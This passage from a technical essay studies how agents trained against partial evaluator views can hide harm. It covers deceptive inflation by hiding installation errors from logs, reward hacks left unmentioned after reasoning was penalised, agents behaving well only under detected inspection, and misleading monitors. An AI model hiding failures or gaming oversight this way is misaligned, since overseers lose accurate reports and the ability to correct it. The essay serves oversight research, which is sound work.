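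The student exceeded the limit on all five tasks, with an average cost of 6.9. Huang and colleagues blame the gap between what the teacher and the student can see. Their explanation fits the rover calculation, but testing it would require the teacher's cost on each task, which their tables don't include.

Huang and colleagues also tested PIGDreamer with parts removed. Without the step that aligns the two internal states, the agent was only slightly better than one with no privileged information, so the privileged critics contributed little by themselves, unlike in the thruster experiment. On PointButton1, even an agent that kept the privileged information after training did no better, so a lack of this information probably wasn't what limited performance there.

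### No cost signal after deployment

An actor trained this way cannot detect a change in its costs. If the real sensor is right 60% of the time instead of 80%, a rover that enters only after "clear" has an expected cost of 2 instead of 1, but it behaves as before. In training, a rising cost would have raised the Lagrange multiplier and changed the policy, but the deployed rover cannot observe its costs.

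Inspecting the wheels and retraining the policy on the results would restore the missing signal, though only after some damage.

Designers often prepare for such differences by varying the simulator during training. If the rover trains with accuracies spread evenly from 60% to 80%, entering after "clear" has an average cost of 1.5. That average meets a limit of 1.5, but the cost at 60% accuracy is still 2, so the designer would have to apply the limit to the worst case rather than to the average.

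### Measuring true costs on real machines

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a way to test a simulation-trained policy before it acts in the real world. The test uses recorded costs from an older policy that is already operating safely. It weights each cost by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded actions, divided by the old policy's probability of taking them.

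For example, suppose the old rover enters tunnel A after half of its "clear" reports and never after "rocky", while the new rover would enter after every "clear" report. The old rover's average cost is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The new rover is twice as likely to enter after "clear", so we weight the costs of those entries by 2 and get an expected cost of 1 for the new rover. If the real sensor is right only 60% of the time, the recorded damage is higher and the same calculation gives 2.

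The operator deploys the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but the test may need more real data. Tangri and Calliess also divide a fixed error probability among successive tests, which limits the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, however many updates there are.

The test requires someone to record the true costs in the real world, which is difficult when damage is hidden. The old policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new one would take, because a rover that has never entered tunnel A provides no evidence about entering it. Tangri and Calliess assume that the policies see the state, but the weights depend only on action probabilities, so the same calculation should work for policies that use observations.

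Researchers could test training on true costs directly by training several agents in one simulator under the same cost limit, then running them on the same real robot. The agents should include one trained with a privileged critic, a student that copies a teacher, and a planner that limits belief cost. Researchers would measure the harm with instruments the agents can't use, and compare it with the cost in simulation and, for the planner, with the belief cost. Repeating the test with a worse sensor than the simulated one would show which agents depend most on an accurate simulator. For the student, they should also report the teacher's simulated cost, to separate the harm caused by copying from the harm caused by moving to a real robot.

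Such a test looks feasible. *PriPG-RL* (2026) used a planner with privileged information to train a policy with a limited view, then deployed that policy on a real four-legged robot among obstacles. But PIGDreamer's results all come from simulation.

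## When the person judging harm sees only part of it

For many harms, no simulator can calculate the true cost, so the designer has to ask a person. That person may see only a photograph, a log or a finished answer, so a limit on the harm they report applies to what they infer from that evidence rather than to the true harm.

### A limit on judged harm

Let ξ be everything that happens in a run and O(ξ) the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief B about which runs could have produced that observation. The judged cost is the average true cost under this belief:

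C_J(ξ) = Σ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) C(ξ′), summed over all possible runs ξ′

This resembles the belief cost, except that the belief is the evaluator's, and the agent may know more than the evaluator. Unlike a rover that leaves its own sensor off, an agent under a limit on judged harm can gain from harm that it knows about but the evaluator does not.

Suppose an operator judges the harm to a rover from a photograph of its body after each job. The photograph doesn't show the wheels, and the operator assumes they are fine.

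| Option | Reward | True harm | Judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow route, which scratches the body | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Rocky route, which damages the wheels | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 1 on judged harm for each job, the rover can't take the narrow route, so it takes the rocky one and does 5 units of harm. With a limit of 2, it would take the narrow route and do only 2 units, so tightening the limit more than doubles the harm. If the limit of 1 applied only to the average over many jobs, the rover would take each route half the time, for an average true harm of 3.5.

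A more suspicious operator doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the operator assigns probability q to wheel damage whenever the body looks clean. The operator then judges the harm to be 5q for both the rocky route and staying put, because the photographs are identical. If q is above 0.2, no option meets the limit of 1, and a harmless rover would have to find a way to prove that its wheels are intact.

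The right value of q depends on the rover's policy. It is 1 for a rover that always takes the rocky route and 0 for one that always stays put. Lang and colleagues show that judged and true values agree on average if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training in response to the judgements.

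### What training learns from a partial view

Lang and colleagues study rewards and set no separate limit on cost, so harm enters their model as lost reward. Their evaluator compares two runs and estimates the total reward of each from the visible part. The evaluator then prefers the first run with this probability:

P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × difference in estimated reward))

The number β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the run that seems better. With β = 1 and a difference of 2, the evaluator picks that run 88% of the time. Real people are less orderly than the model assumes, and Lang and colleagues regard it as optimistic.

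Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats the evaluator's choices between runs as judgements of what actually happened. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the system learns the reward the evaluator estimates for every run, up to a constant. Training then selects the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

Such a policy can go wrong in two ways, which Lang and colleagues define by comparing it with a truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the optimal one and makes the evaluator overestimate its reward by more on average. In overjustification, the policy gives up true reward to make the evaluator underestimate its reward by less than with the optimal policy. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to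 plan the next steps.

If training selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks as good, then the selected policy provably shows at least one of two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification. The selected policy looks better than an optimal one but is actually worse, so its estimated reward minus its true reward must be larger than the optimal policy's. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the selected policy must have a larger average overestimate (deceptive inflation), a smaller average underestimate (overjustification), or both.

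### The installation example

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also keep error messages out of the log, but then a failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. If the log ends after the driver installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

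The table shows the true and estimated rewards in two settings. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log ends after the drivers.

| After installing the drivers | True, 50% success | Estimated, 50% suspicion | True, 10% success | Estimated, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
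| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of succeeding, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. But a policy that hides errors looks better to the evaluator, so training selects it, a failure called deceptive inflation. Training no longer favors hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds about 83%.

When the next installation has only a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. A very suspicious evaluator gives that choice the lowest score, because stopping looks like a hidden failure. Training therefore leads the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, even though it will probably fail where the evaluator can see it. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true reward by 3.5.

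A second example involves NumPy, a Python library that normally leaves no message when it installs successfully. An evaluator who is 90% confident that a silent log means success trains the assistant to skip the installation and let the evaluator assume it worked. An evaluator who is only 10% confident trains it to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the assistant's choices matched the predicted switching points exactly for CUDA and in all but four cases for NumPy.

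### Modelling what the evaluator could not see

If the learning system is given the evaluator's beliefs after each observation, it can treat the feedback as a judgment of the run the evaluator imagined instead of the one that took place. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback then determines the true reward of every run, up to a constant and any changes to the reward function that do not affect the evaluator's average reward for any observation.

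For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. If success is worth 10 in both cases, the average is 10. If it is worth 0 when errors would be logged and 20 when they would be hidden, the average is still 10, and the evaluator gives the same feedback. A system that learned the second pair of values would have a strong incentive to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator was perfect.

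The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, so the feedback determines the reward. Small mistakes in the model of the evaluator's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the learned reward.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that models the evaluator's beliefs, using two settings for each of two examples. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of the four settings. Training with the belief model found it in three, but they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also construct a case in which a reward function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than ordinary training does.

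Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as scratches or wheel damage, because people don't hold probabilities over every possible sequence of states. A run's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes or dislikes it. When giving feedback, the person applies the same likes and dislikes to the features they believe are present.

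In the rover example, the system learns from photographs of the body that a scratch has a cost of 2, but it learns nothing about wheel damage. Suppose the operator also assigns a cost of 5 to one photograph of a damaged wheel. The system can then assign a cost of 5 to the rocky route even when the operator never sees the wheels, provided that it can detect the damage from its own records.

Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the value of every run if each possible combination of true features is a weighted sum of combinations that the person has believed in. The person has to consider every relevant kind of harm, though they don't have to see every run. If the operator always assumes that the wheels are fine, the feedback can't reveal the cost of damaging them.

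The method also requires a model of how the person interprets each observation. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by accepting any model flexible enough to represent everything the correct one could, as long as the feedback still determines the values. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. The proposal is still theoretical, and it would probably be hardest to verify in the case of harms that people overlook.

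### When an assistant restricts what a person sees

Hiding information can serve purposes other than concealing harm. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has the same goal as the person it helps. Only the person knows the details of that goal, and each may see things the other can't.

An action is observation-interfering if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the person a more informative observation. As in Blackwell's theorem, the less informative observation is a noisy version of the more informative one.

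One reason for an assistant to interfere is to pass on something that only it knows. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the other installed software. If the assistant can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so the person can pick any version that remains.

The shorter list contains less information if the person doesn't know why versions are missing. If they know the assistant's rule, they can also tell from the list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always exists in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere in this broader sense. The assistant also doesn't need to take individual interfering actions if it has no private information or can communicate freely with the person.

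The assistant could also show a person something false to learn what they want. Suppose the person is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant can't tell from their choice whether they would prefer one with graphics processors, but it could make one computer appear to have them and observe the choice. In Emmons and colleagues' model, this helps the assistant choose better for the person later. They prove that the assistant doesn't need to do this if it and the person can communicate freely in both directions.

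The third reason is that people make mistakes, and Emmons and colleagues assume they make more when the difference in value looks small. Suppose one of two command options is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual states the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option, which is worth 4 on average. Under the same choice formula as above, with β = 1, a person who reads the summary earns 3.93 on average, and one who reads the manual earns 3.86.

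Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality the person could see and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products. When it had no private information, every additional product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding some products helped more when the assistant knew more, but hiding too many destroyed information the person needed. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product.

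In all these cases, the assistant gains only if the person's true payoff rises. A limit on judged harm removes that safeguard, because hiding harm helps the agent meet the limit. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an installation succeeds half the time, and an experiment that depends on it is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. An assistant with the person's goals therefore turns logging on, whereas Lang and colleagues' assistant learns to keep errors out of the log.

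Filtering is thus easiest to defend when the person knows the filtering rule and doesn't need the missing material to judge harm. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere with observations and let the user override the interference. To check a cost limit, the evaluator would also need the unfiltered record, even if the user prefers the filtered one.

### Evidence from trained models

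Lang and Forré describe earlier cases where this problem appeared in training or testing. In 2017, some evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp. In a 2024 experiment, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then accepted that a checklist was complete. In another 2024 study, people with limited time or expertise overrated a model's answers and programs.

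Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of reward hacks fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

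According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and the 61% figure measures how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse.

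If the two measures track the same shortcuts, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80. So most of the apparent improvement came from how the model wrote about shortcuts.

In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall, though two runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in other models. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

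### Concealment or selection

The Google figures don't show whether the model was trying to hide its shortcuts. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, so if a model mentions its shortcuts only some of the time, penalising the mentions will favour the cases where it doesn't. Making unmentioned shortcuts about 4.5 times as likely relative to the others would raise their share from 11.2% to 36.4%. This could happen without the model representing a reader or aiming to mislead one.

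Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by its effect on the evaluator's estimates, so the definition applies whether or not the policy intends to deceive. Even accepting a penalty to hide errors, as in the CUDA example, doesn't prove intent. A policy may include that step only because runs with it received better feedback.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by changing what the operator can see once training has ended, for example by installing a camera that shows the rover's wheels. A rover that has merely learned to take the rocky route will keep taking it, while one that chooses its route according to what the operator can see will switch once it detects the camera. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to vary whether the rover knows about the camera while keeping the available routes and rewards the same.

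The two rovers can do equal harm, but they call for different checks. A few inspections would reveal the damage done by the rover with the fixed habit, even if it had advance notice. The rover that responds to the camera would behave well during any inspection it detected, so the operator would have to inspect without warning or check for damage afterwards.

### Waiting for the outcome

An operator could wait to judge until the consequences are clear. If the wheel damage always slows the rover within a month, an operator who waits a month will judge the rocky route correctly. If the damage shows within the month only with probability d, and the operator otherwise assumes there is no damage, the average judged harm is 5d. With a limit of 1 on that average, the rover can take the rocky route every time without exceeding the limit unless d is above 0.2. The delay could also lead the rover to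 prefer damage that appears after the month is over.

Waiting helps only if different actions eventually have visibly different results. In the CUDA example, the software is missing whether the assistant stopped early or hid a failed installation, so the user may discover that it is missing and still not know which happened.

Judging only outcomes can also leave the evaluator with a partial view. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that language-model agents learn to deceive because evaluators look mainly at the final result and not at the reasoning and actions that produced it. Delayed judgement is therefore best suited to harms that appear late and are easy to trace to a cause, and it can't replace a record of what the agent did.

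### Giving evaluators more access

Li and colleagues train a second language model as a monitor. The monitor reads the complete record of the agent's interaction and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A verifier, a language model with fixed parameters, checks the monitor's claim against the record. The monitor receives c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c for any error. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ times the monitor's score.

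In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, hiding errors looks 1 unit better than logging them. Hidden failures occur on half of all runs, so if the monitor exposes every one, any penalty above 2 per failure makes logging the better choice. Li and colleagues' general condition requires a penalty above 3 because it compares the penalty with the agent's whole advantage from misjudgement.

The verifier can make mistakes, provided that its average score is never wrong by c/2 or more, where c is the smallest difference between a correct and an incorrect claim. Smaller errors can't reverse the order of the two claims. The agent must also expect a penalty large enough to cancel its gain from deception. Li and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the monitor correctly identifies deception and the agent avoids it at every equilibrium of their game.

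They tested the method on three small models, Gemma3-4B and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. In a role-playing task, it reduced deception by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. Its advantage in completing tasks without deception was 15.3% on a question-answering task with search and 39.8% on a simulated shopping task. The gains persisted when a much less capable model monitored the agent.

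These results support giving evaluators more access, but the guarantee covers only deception that is detectable from the record. If the rover's log omits the state of its wheels, neither the monitor nor the verifier can detect the damage. The payoffs also reward the agent when the monitor makes a mistake, because subtracting a negative score raises the agent's total. The agent could gain by misleading a monitor that learns too slowly.

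The Google incident is another reason to be careful about which evidence the penalty uses. The score penalised the model's descriptions of shortcuts, and the descriptions became less informative. Li and colleagues' monitor has a broader record and adapts as the agent changes, which should make silence a less effective way to avoid the penalty. Their tests on small models don't show how well this would work against a more capable agent that can influence what is recorded.

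For physical harm, the operator can use occasional inspections instead of watching every run. Suppose the operator inspects a random tenth of the rover's jobs and multiplies any wheel damage found by ten. The rocky route then has an average judged harm of 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5, which equals its true harm. Without the multiplication, the average would be 0.5, and the route would meet an average limit of 1. The method works only if the rover can't predict or influence which jobs the operator inspects, and if each inspection finds all the damage. Because the operator records 50 units of harm on one job in ten and none on the others, the limit can apply only to an average over many jobs.
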